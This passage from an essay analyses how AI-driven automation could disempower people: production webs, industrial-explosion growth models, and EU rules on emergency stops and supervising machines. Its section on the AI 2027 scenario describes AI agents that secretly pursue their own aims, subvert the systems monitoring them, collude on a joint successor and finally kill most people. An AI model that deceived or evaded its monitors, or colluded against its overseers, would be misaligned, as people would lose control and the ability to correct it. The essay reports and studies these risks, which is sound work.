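*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. Its real-life example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed that damage, but restoring farmland would be much harder than restoring share prices.

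They also changed the companies' objective from production alone to a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating business leaders. This partly answers Christiano, since a company could pursue growth for its own sake if the leaders its software imitated did. He could reply that software with such aims is misaligned from the start.

In this version, people have to decide together when and how to stop the web. At best, a shutdown leads to decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. Critch and Russell compare people's dependence on the web to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and so have to protect the trees. They want an institution to check regularly whether people could still shut down or redirect what they call the "algorithmic economy".

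Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, explain how people could starve without anyone intending it. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and in more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels is more profitable than growing food on it. Land still goes to the highest bidder, but people can no longer match the top bids. Protesters no longer have the economic or political power to change this.

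Critch had become much more pessimistic by the time he wrote *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at about 85 percent, with 35 points from losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems and 50 from what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which automated industries come to sustain an economy without people. These are personal estimates, not based on a model. He expects a growing and powerful minority of people to accept the outcome.

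Critch wants industries that care for people to stay rich enough to lobby on people's behalf, which is why he moved into healthcare. A commenter asked how people could keep such influence once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said that people must therefore never lose all of that power.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to states and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think these systems serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI takes over the work, most people lose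 their income, and with it their influence as customers.

Besides the competitive pressure that Critch describes, several other incentives push companies in this direction. Companies can copy an AI system much more cheaply than they can train a person, and employers face taxes and rules on human labour that don't apply to AI. People also stop learning skills that a machine may soon have, which makes the machine more necessary. A state could resist these pressures, but companies can use their growing wealth to influence it, and a state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

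Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a state income, but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy because machines outbid them. Relative disempowerment could hide the approach of absolute disempowerment. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that monitored wages would see them rising until shortly before the collapse.

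*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, it argues, the feedback that is supposed to correct them is already weak, and policies designed to preserve the present arrangement might preserve very little. Kulveit and colleagues do say that institutions serve people imperfectly today, and their argument needs only that this could get much worse.

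A stronger objection, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity*, is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the people who would fight back. Workers, voters and governments react to what they expect from AI as well as to what it does, so a major conflict could break out long before machines run the economy. The French regulator's case against Amazon's idle-time alerts is a small example of such resistance.

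This is a serious gap in Critch's control loop, which corrects any company that slows down, while nothing of similar strength opposes the loop until too late. However, Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and explain why people might fail. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but a good outcome is no more likely. A conflict could leave a country with better laws, or lead its government to automate faster in order to win.

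### People as customers

Gordon Seidoh Worley's essay "The Autofac Era" (2025) describes an economy that looks like the Production Web but still needs people. He assumes that nobody will soon build AI with motives of its own, and thinks this is about 70 percent likely to hold for the next five years. In his scenario, AI automates almost all mental work within about three years and almost all physical work a year or two later. Many successful companies have one to three people, who set the machines' goals.

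Most other people live on a basic income, which the state pays from its investments in private companies. They are far richer than people today but feel poor beside the trillionaires. Worley thinks states will pay because companies need customers and because billions of people with nothing to lose could attack the machines. He expects the arrangement to last five to ten years, until somebody builds AI with its own goals.

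Worley's name for this era is slightly misleading, because Dick's factories keep producing regardless of what people want, while Worley's would stand idle if people wanted nothing. This makes Worley's economy much easier to stop, at least for the few who direct it.

The weakest part of his argument is the need for customers. As one commenter pointed out, money that the rich keep stays in the economy, because they invest it or spend it on palaces and rockets instead of the cars and houses other people would have bought. Companies would carry on by making different things. Another commenter thought AI weapons would also make crowds harmless to the rich, and Worley agreed that this was where they differed. If the poor are neither needed as customers nor feared as rebels, his prosperous era depends on the owners' goodwill or on laws the owners can't change.

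### AI as a normal technology

Others doubt that the process will move fast enough to take people by surprise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread as other major technologies have. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the products companies build on it, the early use of those products, and the slow adaptation of working habits and institutions. Tests of a model measure only the first stage, and he sees a big gap between a capable model and a useful product.

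If adaptation takes decades, boards can learn to supervise automated companies and regulators to read their accounts. In a Persuasion (2026) interview with Narayanan, the interviewer recalled a 2017 Silicon Valley prediction that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months. Nine years later, California still had its housing crisis. But the interviewer also said that something on the scale of electricity would hardly be normal.

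The argument is strongest against scenarios that depend on speed and weaker against Critch, who says that processes like the one he describes can arise whether AI develops quickly or slowly. The pump maker's purchase approvals could disappear over two years or twenty. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes the related point that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's most useful contribution to this debate is probably the distinction between stages. Companies' decisions to stop checking what their models do would be much better evidence that the Production Web is forming than the release of a new model.

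### Models and measurements

Researchers have begun to study parts of the process. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) tested AI agents that had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without economic instructions, the agents produced things, traded, helped each other temporarily and bargained over opportunities. This supports the idea that trade among machines can grow without anyone planning it. But the experimenters built in the scarcity that made trade worthwhile, and the results don't show that agents would rather trade with each other than with people.

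*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a mathematical model of trade among people and AI agents. In any equilibrium of the model, the most powerful agents bring no economic benefit to people or to weaker agents. A simple example, separate from the model, shows how trade can shrink. Suppose people spend 100 dollars a month on machine-made goods, and the machine companies buy only 20 dollars' worth of anything from people. People lose 80 dollars a month until their savings run out. After that, the companies can sell to people only as much as they buy from them.

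Money can also return to people through dividends or taxes, so ownership and tax law matter more in this example than the companies' efficiency. The example also differs from Critch's story, in which cheap goods keep people content for years. Cheap goods could do that only while people still had savings, shares or a state income to spend.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how separate a machine economy would be from the human one. They expect it to emerge without a plan and to be highly permeable, so that trade and problems pass easily between the two. The Production Web starts out permeable but ends up closed to human buyers and sellers while still using the same land and water as people. This is worse for people than either a fully connected or a fully separate economy.

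It is harder to measure how far this has gone. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds pressure towards automation in public figures on AI investment and adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity and changes in employment, but notes that it doesn't directly measure full delegation to AI agents. It recommends measuring how well people can override the systems in each sector. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how individuals use language models, argues that workers will probably face competition from teams of people and AI before they face autonomous agents. If the people in such teams follow the AI's judgement instead of their own, and the teams win on cost, human values could lose influence while people still hold the jobs.

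*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) places people's effective influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls its loss permanent only if they also have no realistic way to restore it. Heavy use of AI, or even dependence on it, is not enough to count as disempowerment. People can keep formal authority after losing this influence, as the boards do in Critch's story, so counting human directors or signatures would not reveal the loss.

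Purchase records would be more informative. A statistics office could ask automated companies what shares of their purchases and sales are with other automated companies. If an automated mine did 95 percent of its buying and selling with such companies, a consumer boycott would hardly affect it, even if the other 5 percent supplied every household in the country with cheap goods.

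## Factories that build factories: the industrial explosion and AI 2027

Critch's automated companies escape human control only once they can mine, build and repair things without people. Until then, people can restrain them by refusing to work, even without a law or any understanding of the software. If a power station's technicians stay home, for example, it runs only until something breaks.

Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" once it no longer depends on people to keep running. If a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI systems could keep the power stations going, repair their robots, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI might reach this point. Cotra thinks AI systems would have to reach it before they could wipe out humanity, since until then they would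 be killing the people who repair them. For the same reason, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date at which hostile AI could move against people in its scenario.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots, puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years below 10 percent and thinks fifty years is a better guess.

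### When AI directs human hands

AI could weaken the threat of a strike before robots can replace manual workers. Cotra asked Lee about a stage in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do. Lee thought a whole society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hoped people would refuse. He also thought it would take tens of millions of workers because the remaining tasks are so scattered. For example, a mine in Chile might need someone on site for the last 1 percent of the work.

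Workers have less power than their numbers suggest when an AI controller can talk anyone through a repair. A technician who alone knows why a pump keeps failing can stop a plant by going home, but such a controller needs only one willing person nearby to fix it. A strike would have to include nearly everyone who could do the job, and the controller would be much better placed to coordinate than the strikers.

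Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, treat AI-directed human labour as the first of three stages of rapid industrial growth. It comes first because it needs only better thinking, not better robots. Amazon's software already paces workers, but the AI they imagine would also watch each worker's movements, give advice as the work went on, redesign whole processes and adjust large projects whenever somebody fell behind. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

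- Workers could become about twice as productive. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- Firms could become about three times as productive through better planning and organisation, since the best firms are roughly that far above the average.
- The number of manual workers could double as AI took over office work and its former staff moved to factories and building sites.

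Multiplying these factors gives twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. They call the work a rough research note, and the multiplication is its weakest step. The best firms are probably ahead partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two factors overlap. If they overlapped completely, the gain would be sixfold. Twice as many workers would also need more tools, steel and floor space. Even a threefold gain would be very large, and people would be doing all the physical work while AI made the decisions.

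### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots take over physical work, including making robots. Factories would make parts and machines for one another until together they could reproduce everything they contain, though no single robot would copy itself. An industrial explosion is the very fast growth in physical output that could follow, usually measured by its doubling time.

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate is that self-reproducing robots would take about a year, although an appendix gives a few years. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, as experience makes robots cheaper to produce. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build things, and the doubling time might fall to days or weeks. One piece of evidence for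 this is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days. The other is an extrapolation of cost trends to a billion times as many humanoid robots as today, which is too far to put much weight on.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes no future technology except AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost and can therefore operate robots. He then uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making more steel takes ore, electricity and machinery, and making more machinery takes steel. If every industry's output goes back into expansion, a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which the whole system can grow.

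Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year. If it reinvested half and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no workers for extra factories.

His technical series shows how each complication slows growth. The table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* into doubling times in months. Each row includes the complications in the rows above it.

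| What the calculation includes | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and installing | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 | 15 |

The last row matters more than all the others, and it depends on what somebody decides to do with the output.

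These rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of construction, machinery and metals. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two years to double again. According to Binder, investors would compete for builders and machine tools in the first few years, and factories might employ more people than before. Workers might therefore have the most power to withhold their labour shortly before they lost that power.

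*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* allows production methods to change as well. Robots need no offices or payroll departments. Cheap robot labour would also favour older methods that used more workers and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which had fifty workers where a modern one has five. With such changes, Binder puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

### A toy model of the growth rate

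A simple formula reproduces the main result and shows what it depends on. It is a toy model with one kind of capital and invented round numbers, not Binder's calculation:

g = s·a − d

Here g is the yearly growth rate, s is the share of output that goes into building more capital, a is the yearly output of one unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. Suppose a robot factory makes goods worth as much as itself each year (a = 1) and a tenth of it wears out each year (d = 0.1).

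| Share reinvested | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | About 9 months |
| 50% | 0.4 | About 21 months |
| 20% | 0.1 | About 7 years |

Halving reinvestment more than doubles the doubling time, because worn-out machines still need replacing. If only 10 percent of output is reinvested, the economy stops growing. If a factory produced only half its own value in a year, an economy that reinvested half its output would take 4.6 years to double. The close match with Binder's 20 months is partly luck, since other plausible values of a and d would give a different doubling time.

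### Two sums to check

Binder says a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker at $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot works all 168 hours of the week, as fast as a person and without repairs, which would save $5,040 a week. At half a person's speed and with a quarter of its time lost to charging and maintenance, it would need about 16 weeks. If it also cost $200,000, which is closer to the price of humanoid robots today, it would need two years. Wages would also fall as robots multiplied, so later buyers would save less.

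A slower payback has a limited effect on growth because robots are a small part of what an automated economy has to build. Binder slightly overstates this when he says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In his own technical calculation, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

The other calculation concerns work that machines can't do. If people must still do one task in 20, Binder argues, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers, because everybody freed from the other 19 tasks can do that one. Suppose 100 workers each spend a twentieth of their time inspecting welds. Once robots do everything else, all 100 can inspect welds full time, which is enough for 20 times the output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over four years, and Binder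 expects machines to be able to do the last tasks by then.

Lee's scattered tasks are a problem for this argument. An accountant in Ohio can't fill the gap at a mine in Chile without moving there and learning the job, so the gain would probably be less than twentyfold. The argument also matters for control, which Binder doesn't discuss. During those four years nothing would leave the factories without human inspectors, so a general strike could stop an economy many times larger than today's, and the 5 percent of work not yet automated would become more important to anyone who wanted to keep control.

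### The robot economy of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how such an economy might come about. The AI models of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, take over the research that produces their successors. One of them, Agent-4, secretly pursues its own aims and designs Agent-5 to serve it. The scenario has two endings, and the table follows the one in which the company does not slow down.

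| Date in the story | What happens | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A committee of company leaders and officials sees evidence against Agent-4 and votes 6–4 to keep using it | Stop using it |
| December 2027 | Agent-5, with 400,000 copies that share one memory, advises senior officials | Probably switch it off, if they tried |
| 2028 | America and China open special economic zones where AI plans production and directs human builders | Refuse to build, though hardly anyone sees a reason to |
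| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month | Very little |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems agree to replace themselves with a joint successor | Nothing effective |
| 2030 | Factories spread into areas where people live, and the AI system kills nearly everyone | Nothing |

Existing plants first switch to mass-producing robots that Agent-5 has designed, following the example of car makers that switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. These robots help to build better factories, which make better robots. At first the zones buy materials and energy from the ordinary economy, which lets them grow faster than they could alone. By the time they are as large as the human economy, they have made the mining equipment and solar panels they need to supply themselves. The scenario expects a zone economy without outside trade to double about once a year. This estimate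 is based partly on the fact that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year.

People who have lost their office jobs work in the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of construction. This is Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, and it overlaps with the second because the workers are building the robot factories.

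According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. They lose control because Agent-5 advises them and has subverted the systems that monitor it. The robots don't cause this loss, since the zones open only afterwards, but they make it permanent by removing the need for human workers. The builders in the zones could have stopped the whole project in 2028 by refusing to work, but they saw no reason to.

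The two national systems are also much better at making deals than Dick's autofacs. They have different aims and could have fought, but they agree to divide the future between them and present the agreement to both governments as a peace treaty. Setting rival machines against each other would fail here because the machines can negotiate and people can't check the terms.

AI 2027 describes its scenario as a guess and compares the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario's robot production is fast but not absurd. A million a month is 12 million a year, and *Part 2* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year would be plausible by 2030 if demand surged. The scenario reaches that range about two years sooner, with the help of a superhuman designer. Its political assumptions are harder to test, because they require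 dozens of agencies to waive their rules within months and nobody with access to the factories to find anything alarming.

By early 2026, progress was slower than the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75 percent. METR then estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance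 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They wrote quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The update forecasts when expert-level AI will arrive, not when robots will, so it is most relevant to the first industrial stage. If it is right, AI that can direct a factory's human workers in detail could exist within about a year, long before there are enough robots to replace them.

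### Fast growth in whose service?

How fast machines multiply is a separate question from who controls them, and the same factories could be built whether or not people stay in control. Kokotajlo told The Star (*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025) that if AI stays under control, most people's lives might be largely unchanged, with nearby zones of robot factories making everything they need. If it doesn't, he said, the sky might be full of pollution and the people dead.

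In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the company slows down and builds a superintelligence that is loyal to an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials, so humans keep control of the machines. The committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world, but nobody outside it could have made it do so. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this group would number in the dozens and describes the outcome as "technofeudalism", although it thinks the group would be too divided for a harsh dictatorship.

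The economists Trammell and Korinek find that self-reproducing machines would greatly raise growth and lower the share of income that goes to workers, while wages might rise or fall. Suppose output grows tenfold and labour's share drops from 60 percent to 10 percent. Workers' total pay would rise by two-thirds, but 90 percent of income would go to the owners of machines and land. People could be richer than before and still have little say in what the economy produced.

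Binder expects the same to happen between citizens and states. Governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has supported political accountability. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their citizens, and full automation could put every government in that position. Differences between countries would grow too. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead makes four times as much as its rival, including weapons. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build the best AI and still win the industrial one.

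Growth and broad control can also go together, at least in a scenario. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second scenario by Kokotajlo's team, in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Because so few people could strike, the public would have to hold its power in some other way, such as through votes that bind the owners or by owning the machines.

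### Objections and replies

Most objections to an industrial explosion are about speed, and the one about supply chains usually starts with computer chips. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* suspected that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because chip-making is very complex, has long lead times, and might not double every year even with massive spending. The reader still didn't expect this to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and another reader pointed out that older kinds of chips are much easier to make in quantity. But Binder also accepted that one of his broader sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck. This matters because, as *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* explains, the time a sector's capital needs to produce its own replacement limits how fast the whole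 economy can grow. One essential machine can therefore hold up all 402 industries without this showing in their average.

Chip-making also depends on tacit knowledge. Lee thinks if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies have a strong motive to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn by trial and error. Her answer is convincing for the most profitable factories but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers that nobody has much reason to automate first.

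Construction delays slow growth but don't prevent it. In the toy model with full reinvestment, a six-month delay between paying for a factory and using it lengthens the doubling time from 9 months to 13, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 22. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Lee's experience with robots suggests that the slowest part may come before this growth starts. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot that really works to a hundred million cheap, repairable ones. Binder's calculation starts after most of that time has passed.

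Raw materials other than oil are a lesser obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect. Copper is the metal most at risk, because the remaining ore gets poorer as reserves are mined, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, so the machines would have to run on solar or nuclear electricity. Binder estimates that this would stretch the doubling time towards two years. A reader objected that he had allowed for only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed that this was too little.

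In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, objects to the usual picture of robots building robots because he thinks humanoid robots are too expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production. If a product needs 1,000 motions, a factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots or pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money. The obstacle has been the cost of designing so many specialised machines, and Drexler expects AI to remove it.

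The forecasts depend little on robots being humanoid. Binder uses humanoid robots only as a cautious lower bound, and Davidson and Hadshar also expect other forms to take over. But the form of automation does affect what a strike could achieve. In Drexler's factories, people might still assemble unusual parts into new production lines, a task that comes up too rarely to be worth automating. If they stopped work, expansion would end but existing lines would keep running. A reader of *Thoughts on AI 2027* also objects to humanoid robots, because billions of people can already follow instructions. On that view, the stage in which AI directs people could last much longer than the scenario allows.

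Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Societies could also make a political choice to refuse one. Binder thinks that refusal would not last, because factories would move to the next state or country, and a place that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years. If two equal countries could both grow at his rates, and one reinvested everything while the other consumed half, the first would be producing about twice as much as the second after two years. Like Critch's argument about competitive pressure, this leaves out the possibility that governments make a deal.

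Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. The reply was that demand could come from states, which can spend without limit on an arms race, or from a machine economy with its own aims, which can build more of itself. But if ordinary people decided, they would probably choose to consume far more and reinvest less, and growth would slow as they got what they wanted. The reinvested share, s in the toy model, is therefore partly a measure of who is in charge. If an economy keeps putting nearly everything back into factories, the public probably doesn't control it, whether its owners are machines or people.

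## Rules on supervising and stopping machines: the EU Machinery Regulation and others

People can restrain machines only if someone can stop them and knows when to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive and sets new rules on this from 20 January 2027. It applies to the design and construction of machinery sold or first used in the EU, including imports. Member states may add rules on how companies use machines, as long as these don't lead to changes to the machines that conflict with the Regulation.

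### Machines that learn

Some of the requirements concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour". If one of the pump maker's mobile robots learns shorter routes as it works, its control system must still keep it within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the robot's safety functions in advance, such as how far from a person it must stop. Neither the robot nor its operators may then change a setting in a way that could create a hazard, and people must be able to correct the robot at all times.

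The Regulation also requires safety software in such machines to record data on its decisions, and these records must be kept for a year. Their only purpose is to prove compliance if a national authority asks for them, so the rule gives an injured worker no access.

Manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the way a machine is meant to evolve. That assessment cannot cover what worried Wiener, which was machines finding strategies their designers did not foresee. The limit on movement protects better because it holds even if nobody predicts what the robot will learn.

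### Stop buttons and remote supervisors

Machines must have an emergency stop unless they are hand-held or hand-guided, or a stop would not reduce the risk. The stop must work in every operating mode and end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, though the Regulation sets no specific time limit. The stop must stay engaged until somebody releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. If machines are designed to work together, stopping one must also stop any others that would be dangerous if they kept running. A pause that let the pump maker's robots finish their trips towards a technician would not meet this standard.

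Anyone within reach of a stop button can therefore stop a machine in seconds without asking for agreement. Stopping may lose a few minutes of production or spoil a furnace full of parts. But a stop button doesn't help people who don't know that they need it, as at Milford Haven. Under the Regulation, emergency stops are a backup to other safeguards.

The European Union therefore also regulates what a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine can see. The supervisor must be a person. If the machine has a supervisory function, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movements and an alert when a danger requires intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only when able to see its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not run while the supervisory function is off. It must also protect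 people without relying on the supervisor, by working in an enclosed zone, detecting obstacles, or both.

The Regulation's section on supervision sets no limit on how many machines one person may watch, so a supervisor could have as little time for each alert as an operator facing 300 alarms an hour. Elsewhere, the Regulation tells manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, a concern of Bainbridge's, and a pace of work set by the machine, which is the problem at Amazon's stations.

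### Outside assessment and the change of July 2026

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. Two of them cover systems that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function. One is safety components of this kind, and the other is machines with such systems built in, where the assessor checks only those systems.

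A camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person, and keeps learning from its images, clearly needs outside assessment. If the manufacturer trains the system once and then freezes it, the wording is unclear about whether it needs assessment. A program that learns to schedule jobs does not need outside assessment on this ground, because it has no safety function.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added its own requirements for AI that performs safety functions in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without them for about 18 months. The new requirements are likely to cover human monitoring, risk management and cybersecurity, the examples given in *Machinery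 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. EUROGIP says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, reports that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Industry wanted it, and *AI omnibus* (2026), by the trade association and lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that it saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year by removing a second assessment. Critch would see such arguments as competitive pressure, although the EU has moved and postponed the requirements without abolishing them.

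The same amendment narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and the European Union's explanatory text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or better performance. A factory manager agent sold to raise output fits this exclusion. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so an agent that commands robots directly might qualify. But whether an agent qualifies could depend heavily on how its supplier describes it.

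### The pump maker's plant under these rules

The table applies the Machinery Regulation to some of the unsafe actions that the STPA hazard analysis found in the pump maker's plant, and adds a failure involving several plants.

| What the agent does | Would the Regulation prevent harm? |
|---|---|
| Sends a robot into the lathe bay while a technician is there | Probably, since the robot has to detect him or stay in an enclosed zone |
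| Leaves robots blocking an exit during a fire alarm | Only if whoever assessed the risks thought of it |
| Keeps a lathe running past its maintenance date | Not by itself, since the manufacturer states the interval but the plant has to keep to it |
| Changes the schedule so that a customer's order is late | No, because nobody is in physical danger |
| Copies a bad furnace setting to forty plants | Only where the setting makes a particular furnace dangerous |

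The Regulation treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole, and the risk assessment then has to include their interactions. A company that builds such an assembly for its own use counts as the manufacturer. The pump maker might therefore become responsible for assessing the whole line if it links its lathes, furnace and robots through an agent. It is less clear whether a shared schedule is enough to make them one machine.

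Plants in different countries are very unlikely to count as one machine, even if a single controller runs them all. Each plant could comply fully while the controller made the same mistake in every one. If the controller ran forty plants, workers in one could press their emergency stops, but the controller could send that plant's orders to the other thirty-nine. To stop the controller, somebody would need authority over its software and the means to run the plants without it, and a law about machines doesn't supply either.

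### Advice on keeping a way back

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 comes closer to this problem, because it covers AI systems that advise or control a plant. It is voluntary. Besides keeping a person in the loop and a conventional fallback, it recommends several preparations for stopping an AI system:

- The contract with the supplier should let the operator switch off AI features.
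- The plant should decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before it returns to other controls.
- Emergency plans should include how to bypass or replace the system.
- Logs should record the AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its commands from a person's.

If a plant followed this advice, its operators could remove the agent and keep producing. The switch might take minutes or days, depending on how often they had practised it. The company would have to keep paying to maintain controls and skills that it hopes not to use.

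A threshold for returning to conventional control works only if the drop in performance is detected. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* describes a test at the Swedish research institute RISE in which AI agents monitored a simulated timber dryer. They could diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor gradually drifted, none of the agents identified the fault. The wood was damaged in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

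A person might also have missed such a slow change, but the result supports CISA's advice to train staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says an agent's tools determine how much it can see and how dangerous it can be. Elektroniktidningen adds that an agent which slows or stops one machine can cause trouble elsewhere in production, so even permission to stop equipment needs limits.

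### Software that directs people

An emergency stop doesn't protect workers from software that sets their pace or pay. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses this for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a platform may not leave the decision to dismiss someone to an algorithm, and it has to tell workers how its software watches and rates them. Nor may it track people who are off duty or try to predict who will join a union. The ban on predicting union membership protects workers' ability to coordinate, because a company that knew who was about to organise could act first.

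Companies also have to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers will be able to contest decisions and have a person review the significant ones. These rights let workers challenge the software's decisions but not stop the software. A review could take days, and a rider who has lost access to the app may earn nothing in the meantime.

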